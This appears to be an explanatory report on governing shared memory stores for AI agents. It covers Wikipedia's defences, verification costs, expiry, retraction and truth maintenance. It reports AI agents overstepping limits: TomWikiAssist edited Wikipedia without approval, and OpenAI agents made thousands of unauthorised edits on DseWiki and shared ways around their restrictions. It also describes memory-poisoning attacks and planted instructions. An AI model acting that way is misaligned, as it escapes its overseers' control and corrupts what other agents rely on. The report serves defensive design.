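| Good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Good-faith newcomers still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The share of newcomers who edited in good faith stayed roughly level from 2006 onward, so a growing number of vandals does not explain the change. Newcomers were less likely to stay if someone reverted their first edits, and even less likely if the revert came through an automated tool. This evidence is observational, so newcomers whose edits were reverted may have differed in other ways. The extra effect of tools on good-faith newcomers also only just reached statistical significance.

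The tools also limited discussion that might have helped. When a newcomer started a discussion about a revert, editors who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits quickly, replied 7% of the time, compared with 53% for editors who had used Twinkle, a browser add-on.

A rejected agent can simply try again, without the discouragement a volunteer would feel, but its owner may switch off contributions if the store keeps refusing good entries without explanation. The store would then also lose the agent's later corrections and reports of failure. Each refusal should therefore include a reason and a way to appeal.

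### Wikipedia's rules for AI edits

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but each needs approval and a human supervisor. Language models can produce plausible articles much faster than volunteers can check them. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that generating bogus content quickly is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly.

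In March 2026, Wikipedia editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. The earlier guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. Translation from another language's Wikipedia is also exempt.

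IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in October 2026. By then, the edit filter could flag possible AI-generated text and citations, and the editing page warned users who pasted text with traces of a chatbot. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that hallucinations had become less common in newer models but were still "very, very bad", as Kitson reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026).

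In early March, an agent called TomWikiAssist broke the approval rule. The agent, operated by the technology executive Bryan Jacobs, researched and wrote articles on its own until editors blocked it, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). In a blog post that Gizmodo quotes, it admitted editing at scale without approval but insisted that its edits were cited and accurate. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March guideline, told Reporters' Lab that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day." Even if TomWikiAssist's edits were accurate, the block made sense, because the approval rule lets editors assess a bot before they have thousands of its edits to check.

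A much larger case occurred on DseWiki, a small German-language programming wiki. OpenAI's agents, which were not supposed to write on the public internet, made more than 15,000 edits there in May and June 2026, according to tbreak (2026). They first managed to write on 24 May, so they averaged roughly 400 edits a day. In June they began to address one another, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

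The agents had in effect turned the wiki into a shared store that nobody supervised. Checking entries for truth would not have solved the problem, because a description of how to get around a restriction can be accurate. A store needs rules about which kinds of content agents may share, as well as checks for accuracy.

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, linked OpenAI's agents to unauthorised activity on its sites and to an outage (Holt, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, 2026). The evidence is weaker here, because Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents and that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The edits were not on pages that general readers would see, and the foundation found no sign that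 anyone had compromised its systems or data.

### Where the analogy fails

Wikipedia can respond to AI edits mainly by keeping them out, but a knowledge base built for agents has to accept them. Four differences also make Wikipedia's other defences less effective in such a knowledge base.

Agents may act on an error within seconds after it appears. A person who reads a vandalised article is usually only misinformed, but an agent may run a command or write a new entry based on the false information. Reverting the edit fixes the page but doesn't undo those effects, which the section on corrections covers.

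Few agents watch pages. On Wikipedia, some readers become editors when they see a mistake, but an agent normally retrieves an entry, finishes its task and ends its session. Every popular entry could therefore end up like "Message", with many readers and nobody to repair it.

One person can also create any number of agents and have them praise each other's entries. A limit of ten edits a day per agent would still let someone with 1,000 agents make 10,000 edits a day. New identities should therefore start with little influence.

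An agent may treat an entry as an instruction. A person who read "Skip the integration tests" in an encyclopedia would wonder who wrote it and why, but an agent reads it in the same context window as the user's request and may not reliably tell the two apart.

### Deliberate poisoning of agent memory

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false or harmful material that influences what it does later. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested how often this succeeds when the attacker has no direct access to the memory. They ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the same language model. In each case, they checked whether the harmful material entered memory and then whether it affected a later session.

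| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful material entered memory | 34% | 67% |
| It affected a later session, once stored | 17% | 65% |

When the two steps are combined and the results averaged over the types of attack, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% of those on Hermes affected a later session. Hermes writes to memory more readily. It also loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw's agent has to search for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the more freely an agent writes and retrieves, the easier it is to poison. That is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show how much each setting matters.

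The researchers also tried four existing defences that look for malicious instructions in incoming text. The best one caught 68% of the attacks, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Two others flagged about half of the harmless inputs. Three of the defences were retrained or adapted to this kind of attack, but none beat the best original score.

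When attacks are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can flag far more harmless entries than hostile ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidate entries are hostile. The best defence would stop 68 of them, let 32 through and flag 999 harmless entries. If the store rejected everything it flagged, it would lose about fifteen good entries for each hostile one it stopped. It is therefore better to review flagged entries than to reject them automatically.

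*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* used only one language model and excluded memories that several users share, so its rates do not apply directly to a shared store. Choosing a different memory system probably won't solve the problem. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked poisoned material through sequences of tasks in five memory systems and found all five susceptible, though to very different degrees. They also distinguish material that persists in its original entry from material that spreads when the system writes new entries. A defender who deletes only the original entry may leave poisoned material in use in the newer ones.

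Dash and colleagues recommend several defences, though they did not test them as a set:

- Define precisely what agents may store. An instruction to save anything useful is too vague.
- Keep outside material separate from the user's own instructions when an agent decides what to store, and record the source of each entry.
- Exclude untrusted material when the system summarises a session, so that the summary does not hide where it came from.
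- Monitor stored entries, and check whether they call for actions or contacts that the agent has no permission for.

The last check works well against hostile edits because it does not depend on suspicious wording. "Skip the integration tests" reads like ordinary advice, but it conflicts with a rule that agents must run the tests before they release code. Capping an entry's confidence at the trust level of its source, as Singh's system does, would also limit how much repetition could raise that confidence.

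### Which defences carry over

| Defence on Wikipedia | In a shared store |
|---|---|
| Revision history and quick reverts | Keep both, and let owners revert everything one agent wrote |
| Filters and bots | Keep them for blatant cases, and measure how many good edits they block |
| Approval and blocking of bots | Keep both, and tie each agent to a person or organisation that answers for it |
| Rate limits | Apply them to the owner's total as well as to each agent |
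| Page protection | Protect entries by how many agents read them and how much harm an error could do |
| Watchlists and patrol | Replace volunteers with assigned reviewers and automatic alerts |
| Reputation from surviving text | Replace it with results of independent tests |
| Immediate publication | Replace it with quarantine for risky edits |
| Readers' own scepticism | Replace it with limits on what a retrieved entry can make an agent do |

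Watchlists need the most new work. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that a quick look at a Wikipedia edit would take 30 seconds. At that speed, a store with 1,000 edits a day would need about eight hours of review. Thirty seconds is enough to find a deleted entry or a string of nonsense, but far too little to check a believable lie. Reviewers could spend most of their time on edits to widely read entries and a little on random edits elsewhere, because a hostile edit may stay unused for weeks. The software can also alert agents' owners when someone changes an entry that their agents rely on.

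Blocking works better in a store than on an open website because the store's owners can revoke an agent's credentials and, if necessary, those of every other agent with the same owner. They can do this only if software, not the agent, attaches the agent's identity to each edit.

Quarantine hides an edit from other agents until it passes a check. This prevents the brief exposure to bad edits that Wikipedia accepts, but it also delays good corrections. If driver 4.1 begins to corrupt data, agents should not have to wait a day for a reviewer to approve the warning. While the edit waits for review, the store can keep serving the old entry with a notice that a change is pending, and agents can postpone any risky action that depends on that entry.

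For the test lesson, the software treats "Skip the integration tests" as a new candidate, so the edit does not inherit the old wording's 71% confidence. Because every agent can read this entry, the edit waits in quarantine while agents continue to see the reviewed version. The reviewer finds no log that supports the edit, rejects it and checks what else the same owner's agents have changed.

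## Checking an entry before acting on it

A reviewer can judge whether the evidence supported the test lesson when it entered the store, but the agent that retrieves the lesson later has to check whether it is right for the machine the agent is working on. This check matters because little else prevents an agent from acting on a bad entry. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, readers repeated a false entry almost every time if nothing in the store disputed it.

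### The reader's procedure

The cheap steps come first, so that an agent can drop a bad entry before spending much on it.

1. Compare the entry's scope conditions with the present case. If the result is "violated", set the entry aside. If it is "unknown", look for the missing value.
2. Look at the entry's age and source. The date that matters is the last real test of the claim, which may be much older than the last edit.
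3. Open the cited evidence, and confirm that it exists and supports the claim as worded.
4. Run a cheap test if one exists. It has to be a test that the entry could fail.
5. Act on the entry, do without it, or ask someone who knows.
6. Report the outcome and which checks came before it.

An agent that wants advice on formatting a file can stop after the second step, but an agent that is about to delete data needs to complete all six.

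An agent that runs out of time for the fourth step has not passed it. *Safe Under Budget?* found that web agents with too little room for verification sometimes finished the task with unsafe side effects. The study tested only a small model, with seven billion parameters, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model. Software can block a risky action until the agent has logged the check.

### GitHub Copilot's shared memory

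GitHub's coding assistant Copilot already works roughly this way. Several agents share its memory, including one that writes code, one that reviews it and a command-line tool. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* describes a memory entry with four fields and gives an example about an API's version number.

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the interface's version number synchronised |
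| Fact | The number must match in the client library, the server code and the documentation |
| Citations | One line in each of three files |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs |

In the example, the reviewing agent writes this entry after it sees an experienced developer change all three lines together. When another agent starts a session on the same repository, the software puts the most recent entries into that agent's prompt, with an instruction to look up the cited lines before using an entry. If the code contradicts the fact, or the lines don't exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If the lines support the fact and the entry is useful, the agent should store it again, which refreshes its date.

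GitHub considered a background service to merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and remove stale entries, but decided to start without one because of the engineering work and model costs, and because agents would still have to check entries against the code when they read them. For example, a logging convention may exist on one branch and never reach the main version of the program, so an entry describing it can be right for one reader and wrong for another. An agent can tell whether the entry applies by checking the code on its own branch.

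GitHub then compared users' results with and without the memory:

| Outcome | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Developers merged the coding agent's pull request (its proposed change) | 90% | 83% |
| Developers gave positive feedback on a review comment | 77% | 75% |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). But the company was measuring its own product and gave no sample sizes. It also compared memory with no memory, so nobody can tell how much the citation check contributed.

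In a separate, more direct test of the check, GitHub planted entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and stored corrections, but it doesn't give the number of cases. These falsehoods are about the easiest for a citation check to catch, because the citations themselves are bad. An entry such as "Always run tests serially" is harder to check, because it could cite the line that connects the tests to a real database, which is relevant but isn't evidence of a deadlock. An agent can check a version number by reading the code, but it usually has to run the program to check a lesson about how the program behaves.

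Copilot Memory has spread since then, although GitHub still labels it a public preview. It has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In May, GitHub added an off switch for each repository and began showing users, before an agent stores an entry, whether only they or every contributor will see it (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). According to the VS Code documentation, an agent can now upvote an entry it has verified, or downvote an outdated one and store a replacement. Asking Copilot to forget an entry only downvotes it. To delete a repository fact for everyone, an administrator has to use the settings page.

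GitHub states in its current documentation that Copilot uses only validated facts. The engineering post describes validation as an instruction in the prompt, which an agent could fail to follow, and it is unclear whether any software enforces the check. Copilot also stores personal preferences, which have no code to check against, so it relies on its "best judgment" for those.

### The entries that agents leave unchecked

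Looking up three lines of code takes seconds. When each check takes longer, an agent with many entries has to choose which ones to check. Nakayashiki (2026) found in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* that agents tend to skip an important kind of entry.

In the main experiment, an agent took over six one-line memories about a business with declining figures. One memory recorded a ban on a targeted discount that had shown some good results but had hurt customer retention. Each memory linked to a source record, and the agent could open two of the six. In the critical version, a newer record had withdrawn the ban, and an agent that opened that memory's source would see the newer record directly beneath it. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to choose among five actions.

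When the memory described a discount as banned, six Claude and GPT models opened the record behind the ban in only 20% of episodes. When it described the same discount without a ban, they opened the record 67% of the time. In the episodes where the ban was out of date, the models still obeyed it in 116 of 150 decisions (77%). The rate was 75% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

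All 32 agents that had opened the record containing the correction followed the newer version, compared with 2 of the 118 that had not. When Nakayashiki used one of the two slots to show every agent that record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten further models from other organisations also improved.

That intervention needed someone who already knew which record mattered, so Nakayashiki tried two cues that a real store could provide. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no measurable difference. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options worked much better. In a store with three such constraints, one of them outdated, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150.

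The sentence helps agents find constraints, but it is less good at helping them pick out the outdated one. Agents allowed only one check chose the outdated constraint 44% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three. That constraint also blocked the tempting action, and the rule may do worse when the outdated constraint doesn't. These scripted scenarios also don't show how often bans go out of date in working stores. The neglect also depended on how few records agents could open. When they could open four of the six, they opened the right one 89% of the time.

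"Parallel tests deadlock" is this kind of entry, since it rules out an option and sounds settled.

A store could also include a hint about which entry to check first, but the wording can decide whether agents follow it. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) compared naming an entry by its identifier with giving a reason that picks out the same entry. Across six models, the reason worked 35 percentage points better. Claude Opus 5 checked the right entry in none of 40 episodes with the identifier and in all 40 with the reason. In a later run, adding the identifier after the reason brought the count back to none. For nine other models, the average gain from using the reason was only 7 points, and the true gain could be zero.

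More checking did not always lead to better decisions either. The reason moved Opus 5's choices towards the current record and Claude Fable 5.1's away from it. Owners who test such a hint should measure both what agents open and what they decide.

### Warning labels

It takes less work to attach a warning to everything that comes out of the store. In August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* reported that one such warning had cut a kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The figures come from Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, a company that builds tools for agents. Argha's conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, describes a preamble that the server adds to stored text to warn the reader that another agent wrote it and that it may be stale.

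The talk's published abstract gives the same two percentages but no models, number of trials or definition of contamination, and it describes some types of attack as unsolved. The result is therefore a reason to try a label but a weak basis for predicting its effect elsewhere. In earlier experiments, a note that several news reports shared one source changed the answers of some models but not others, which is some reason for caution.

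Even if we take the result at face value, contamination got through in a third of cases. The foundation calls this "a terrible security boundary" and recommends judging risk by what an agent will do with the text. A note may be reliable enough to help explain a program but not to authorise a change to it. Argha's design also records a fingerprint of the relevant files when an agent writes an entry. If a file later changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, which gives the reader a specific reason to check that entry, unlike a warning that appears on every entry.

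### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an entry is wrong for the present case, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of the check. An agent that skips the check expects to lose pL. One that runs it pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on average, from errors the check misses. Checking is better when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an entry has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check finds 90% of errors, a mistake wastes 60 minutes and the check takes 2. The check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × 60 = 5.4 minutes, so it is worth doing. The expected time lost falls from 6 minutes to 2.6, including the check. With the other numbers unchanged, the check takes more time than it saves when the chance of error is below 2/54, or about 3.7%.

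The rule assumes that a check never rejects a correct entry. If it does so with probability f, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of F, the right side becomes c + (1 − p)fF. In the example, a check that rejects one correct entry in ten, and loses 60 minutes each time, adds 5.4 minutes on average. The total is then 7.4 minutes, so the agent would do better not to check. An agent that rejects useful notes may need more turns and money to finish its task. Argha reports that a coding agent needed 30 turns and $1.31 to answer a question about an unfamiliar repository, but 5 turns and $0.16 with another agent's notes.

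The value of d depends on the kind of error. Reading the deadlock log would reveal a miscopied driver version, but not a false deadlock message from the driver. An agent should therefore consider how the entry is most likely to be wrong and choose a check that could reveal that error. *Anytime Verified Agents* describes a system that applies a similar principle to reasoning in general. The system divides a fixed computing budget among search, sampling and verification according to need, so that easy problems use less than hard ones.

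In a shared store, one agent's check can also protect later readers. If a test takes 30 minutes and saves each reader 5.4 minutes on average, no single agent has a reason to run it, but it saves time overall once six agents would otherwise rely on the entry. The store's owners should commission such tests, because an agent judged only on its own task will leave them to others.

### Expiry dates

When GitHub opened the Copilot preview, it announced that entries would expire after 28 days. GitHub now deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and successfully validating and using an entry can restart the 28-day period.

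Expiry suits facts about code, because an agent can read the code again if the entry is gone. It works less well for lessons that are hard to relearn. An entry about a certificate that a team renews once a year would disappear eleven months before anyone needed it. Frequent use can also keep a bad entry from expiring if the validation is weak. If agents counted each successful serial run as a validation, the entry "Always run tests serially" would never expire.

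When lessons like these reach an expiry date, requiring a new check is better than deleting them. The cost rule can set the date. Suppose an entry was certainly right at its last test, and 1% of the store's entries go out of date each month. The store's owners could estimate that rate by retesting a random sample. With the figures above, the entry's chance of error reaches the 3.7% threshold after just under four months. If a mistake would waste ten hours instead of one, the threshold falls to 0.37%, which the entry reaches in about eleven days.

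An entry can be tested recently enough for a trial run but not for a release, so a store should show the date of the last test and let each reader apply its own limit. A known change should affect an entry immediately, however recently it was tested. For example, if the driver version is a scope condition, upgrading the driver makes the entry return "violated".

### Entries that no cheap test can settle

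Some claims, such as "The payment provider never charges a card twice for the same request", concern rare events or actions that nobody can safely try. An agent can send a repeated request to the provider's test system, but passing that test doesn't prove that the live system behaves the same way under load.

Faults that appear only sometimes are also difficult to check for. If a fault occurs in 20% of runs, five independent runs have a 67% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8⁵). One parallel run that passes is poor evidence that deadlocks can't happen, although one that deadlocks is enough to show that they can.

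When checking an entry would take too much effort, the agent can reduce the loss L instead. It can make a backup, work on a disposable copy of the database, or release the change to 1% of users first. Sometimes this makes L so small that the entry no longer needs checking. If the agent can't make the action reversible, it should ask a person, stating which entry it wants to rely on and what it could not verify. Without those details, the person would have even less information than the agent. If nobody can answer, the agent should not take the action and should report why.

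### The test lesson in use

An agent on a new team retrieves the lesson that parallel integration tests deadlock. Its machine has driver 4.1, two cores and a real database, so the entry's conditions return "met". The entry shows that an agent last tested the claim three weeks ago by looking directly at the database's locks, and this matches the linked log.

Confidence in the entry is 71%, so there is a 29% chance that it is wrong. On this machine, a needless serial run wastes ten minutes. A parallel trial on a disposable copy of the database also takes ten minutes and would expose a false lesson 80% of the time. For a single run, the trial would save an average of 0.29 × 0.80 × 10, or 2.3 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so the agent should skip it and run the tests serially.

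But this team runs its tests ten times a day, which raises the expected saving to 23 minutes on the first day. The trial also has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a true lesson, which would lead to a ten-minute deadlock. That risk adds 1.4 minutes to the expected time lost, for a total of 11.4 minutes, so the trial is worth running. The trial deadlocks, so the agent keeps the tests serial and reports the result, which the store gives less weight because of the shared driver.

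A month later, the team upgrades to driver 5.0. The next agent to retrieve the lesson runs its check, which returns "violated" within a second, so the agent doesn't follow the lesson. The only recorded pass on driver 5.0 used sixteen cores, so the agent first tries parallel tests on a copy of the database. They pass, and it reports the result with the driver version and core count.

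## Correcting, replacing and retracting entries

After the team's upgrade, the store has a new result showing that parallel tests pass with driver 5.0 and two cores. The older lesson could still be right, because it covers only driver 4.1. An entry can stop being good advice in three ways, and each needs a different correction.

| What happened | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | "This repository uses driver 4.1", after the upgrade | Supersede: add the new entry, link it to the old one and record the date of the change |
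| The claim was always wrong | "Parallel tests deadlock", if the tests were only slow | Retract: withdraw the entry and check everything derived from it |
| The claim was too broad | "Always run tests serially" | Narrow: restate it with the conditions that the evidence supports |

An agent can discover any of the three when it follows an entry and gets a bad result. Repeating the original test under the original conditions helps to tell them apart. If parallel tests still deadlock on driver 4.1 with two cores, the observation was sound and only its date or scope needs correcting. If the tests pass repeatedly under those conditions, the claim was probably wrong from the start.

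Retracting an outdated entry removes it for teams that still need it, such as those using an older version of a driver. It is also a mistake to mark a false entry as outdated, because this records the claim as something that used to be true, and agents will repeat it whenever someone asks about the past.

### Old entries that stay active

An outdated entry can be worse than an empty store. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that learns which tool works for each type of task. Partway through, the right tool changes without notice. The table shows the success rate after a full reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

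| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep every entry active | 21.0% |
| Replace an entry when a new success arrives | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear all memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

The second method fails because it replaces an entry only after a success, and an agent that keeps following the old entry never succeeds.

TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and a value, which is what it claims. Two entries conflict if they have the same key and different values. TEPA counts the observations that support an entry (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates its validity as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It archives the entry if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations.

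That rule alone would be slow, because an entry with 20 supporting observations would need 49 conflicting ones before its estimate fell below 0.3. So TEPA also archives an entry when its recent success rate drops below 34%, which can happen after three outcomes. The archived entry stays available for audit, and TEPA can reactivate it if the world changes back.

These tests used simple programs in place of a language model, so they show what happens when an agent follows its memory mechanically. A repeat with real files gave almost the same figures. When a language model answered questions about updated facts, TEPA scored 89.0%, the same as a rule that kept the newest value. Keeping the newest value is enough when somebody states the new fact, but not when an agent has to infer the change from its failures.

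The hard part is choosing the key, which has to include the scope conditions. If the key were only "parallel integration tests", the pass on driver 5.0 would conflict with the deadlock on driver 4.1, and enough such passes would cause a correct entry to be archived.

### Truth maintenance

Archiving an entry raises the question of what to do with entries that other agents derived from it. AI researchers worked out how to track such dependencies decades ago and called the method truth maintenance. In Jon Doyle's 1979 system, each belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists beliefs that together support it. A belief is "in" if all the beliefs listed in at least one of its justifications are in, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the program relabels those that depended on it. A justification can also require that some belief be out, as in "assume the tests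 are safe unless there is evidence of a deadlock".

Doyle's labels describe a single consistent set of beliefs. To work with several such sets at once, de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If some assumptions together lead to a contradiction, the program records them as a "nogood" set. This affects only the conclusions that need all of those assumptions.

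This suits a shared store because its readers work under different conditions. For example, "parallel tests deadlock" holds under {driver 4.1, two cores}, and "parallel tests pass" holds under {driver 5.0, two cores}. An agent can choose between them with the same check it runs on scope conditions. However, the number of possible sets doubles with each added assumption, so 20 assumptions allow more than a million sets.

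### A cascade, step by step

Suppose nobody had checked the database's locks before admitting the test lesson, and agents had built on it. Entry 1 supports entries 2 and 3, and entry 3 also depends on entry 4, which came from another team's service.

| Entry | Claim | What it relies on | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel integration tests deadlock on driver 4.1 | The driver's error messages | Retracted |
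| 2 | On driver 4.1, set the test program to one worker | Entry 1 | Withdrawn |
| 3 | Driver 4.1 has a locking bug | Entry 1, or entry 4 | Kept, with lower confidence |
| 4 | A payroll service deadlocked on driver 4.1 | The database's own list of locks | Unchanged |

An engineer then watches the locks during a parallel run and finds no deadlock. The tests were slow, and the driver had reported slow queries as deadlocks. The engineer retracts entry 1. Entry 2 has no other justification, so it is retracted too. Entry 3 stays because entry 4 still justifies it.

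Entry 3 would stay "in" under Doyle's labels, but its confidence should fall. If it started at 10% and entries 1 and 4 each counted as one pass of the 80/20 test, losing entry 1 would lower it from 64% to 31%, or from moderate to low. The retraction removes evidence for the bug without adding evidence against it. De Kleer similarly distinguishes not believing a statement from believing its negation.

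Entry 3 keeps its support because entry 1 or entry 4 alone is enough to support it. If the argument had needed both, entry 3 would have lost its support too. A plain list of parents doesn't show this difference, so the agent that writes an entry has to record which parents are needed together and which are alternatives.

Other entries may rely on the driver's faulty deadlock messages without descending from entry 1, so a search of its descendants would miss them. If the retraction names those messages as the cause of the error, software can search the provenance records for every entry that relied on them.

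### What current systems do with a cascade

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present their system as a descendant of this work. PACMI gives each entry one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which entries it directly replaces, and PACMI marks those as superseded. It then follows the links from those entries, marking any entry they supported as needing verification and any decision that used such an entry as historical only. PACMI keeps all the original text, but for questions about the present it ranks entries by state in the order listed above, with active entries first.

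The researchers tested PACMI on 100 invented cases. Each case had six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that assumed an outdated fact, and one about the past.

| Method | Present | Outdated assumption | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite entries in place | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| Link related entries (the best competitor) | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% |

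Overall, PACMI answered 99% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best competitor. Rewriting entries in place did badly on questions about the past because it had erased the older values.

The cascade contributed little to PACMI's lead. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions with such assumptions. Each case had only six memories, so the answering model nearly always received the new evidence even without the cascade, which might help more in a larger store. The benchmark also supplied the dependency links, which a real store would have to record or infer.

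MemTX, the system by Li and colleagues that separates recording an observation from committing it as a belief, also repairs what came after a bad commit. If an agent aborts a set of writes or revokes a committed belief, MemTX follows the recorded links and treats each descendant by type:

- It revokes beliefs permanently.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies, so that agents can rebuild them from the surviving sources.
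- For actions such as refunds, it logs either that someone has to reverse the action or that the effect has escaped and is irreversible. It does not reverse the action itself.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while certain uncommitted writes are pending. In a test of 24 refund episodes, it was the only one of nine methods that caused no wrong refund with any of five language models. On a broader set of 90 cases, it had the highest success rate with four of the models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, its success rate of 75.6% was nearly level with the 77.8% of a competitor that also cascaded revocations, but that competitor caused harm in a quarter of the refund episodes. Removing the cascade from MemTX lowered its success rate by about 11 points.

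MemTX failed in two kinds of case. In one, an agent copied private material into a shared summary without declaring the source. Every method failed every such case with every model, because nothing linked the summary to its source. In the other, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction. The retry no longer looked late, so the check for late writes let it through. This is another reason to keep rejections where the gate can find them.

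Unlike Doyle's system, MemTX would revoke entry 3 despite the support from entry 4, and PACMI would mark both entries 2 and 3 as needing verification, according to their published rules. Both choices are cautious, but they discard information about the remaining support. A shared store should recompute an entry's confidence from its remaining justifications and send it for verification only if the result leaves its status in doubt.

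### Corrections that look like duplicates

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests MemClaw, a live commercial service. Three of the five authors work for MemClaw's maker, Caura.ai. They also built the test program, ArgusFleet, and made it open source so that others can repeat the tests.

To test provenance, ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains of four entries (an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a verification), each naming its parent. It then started from the last entry in each chain and followed the parent identifiers back to the first. It rebuilt all 50 chains with the correct writers, in about 1.2 seconds each. Earlier runs had lost some chains because MemClaw refused writes that arrived too fast, so agents need to retry a refused write before adding entries that depend on it.

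The test shows that MemClaw preserves links that agents declare. Retracting an entry also requires following those links in reverse to find everything derived from it, which ArgusFleet did not test. A store should therefore index each entry's children.

To test how MemClaw handles contradictions, ArgusFleet sent it pairs of conflicting facts, such as two different regions for the same service. In the 90 cases where MemClaw admitted both facts, it always marked the older one as outdated and linked the newer one to it. But it resolved only 98 of the 200 cases overall, because it refused 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates.

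MemClaw checks for duplicates before it stores an entry and for contradictions afterwards. This order is a flaw because contradictory entries can have nearly the same text, such as "The service runs in region A" and "The service runs in region B", so the duplicate filter can reject an entry before it is checked for contradictions. Part of the problem came from ArgusFleet's repetitive wording, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. The figure of 98 out of 200 is therefore a poor estimate of how often this would happen in normal use.

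Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions first whenever a write has a clear subject, property and value. For a shared store, the safer order is:

1. Save the incoming report unchanged.
2. Compare its claim and scope conditions with those of existing entries.
3. If they conflict, decide whether to supersede, retract or narrow, or send the conflict to review.
4. Only then group true duplicates, and keep each report.

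Comparing dates is not enough for the third step. Each of MemClaw's 90 successes means only that the newer write replaced the older one, whichever was true. If a confused agent later wrote "Parallel tests are safe on driver 4.1", a newest-wins rule would replace a well-tested lesson with that claim.

ArgusFleet also found that an agent could fetch another group's entry by its identifier without permission to read it. MemClaw's operators fixed this the next day. Retracted entries can get through in the same way if only the search page marks them as retracted, because an agent that saved an entry's identifier can still fetch it without seeing the retraction. Every method of fetching an entry therefore has to return its status.

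### Retracted papers that stay in use

Science has formal retractions and public databases of them, yet people who use retracted work often don't learn of the retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, cites a 2021 analysis of biomedical articles, which found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. Some of the other passages may have cited the paper for a harmless reason, without relying on false results.

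Retraction reduces citations. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers in the years before retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years after. About one in 200 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 cited work that had been retracted in an earlier year.

The remaining citations are spread across many retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) took a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. OpenAlex, the citation database used in the study, correctly flagged 392 of the 397 as retracted, but the researchers who cited them may never have opened it. According to Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers*, some papers have gained more citations since their retraction than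 before it.

Conclusions built on a retracted result are harder to correct than citations to it. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included such trials in their combined results. Those results stay the same after a retraction unless someone recalculates them. In April 2026, a journal retracted a study of ChatGPT in education that had been cited 504 times. The flyingpenguin blog post *Integrity Breach* complains that the notice revoked nothing that others had built on the study.

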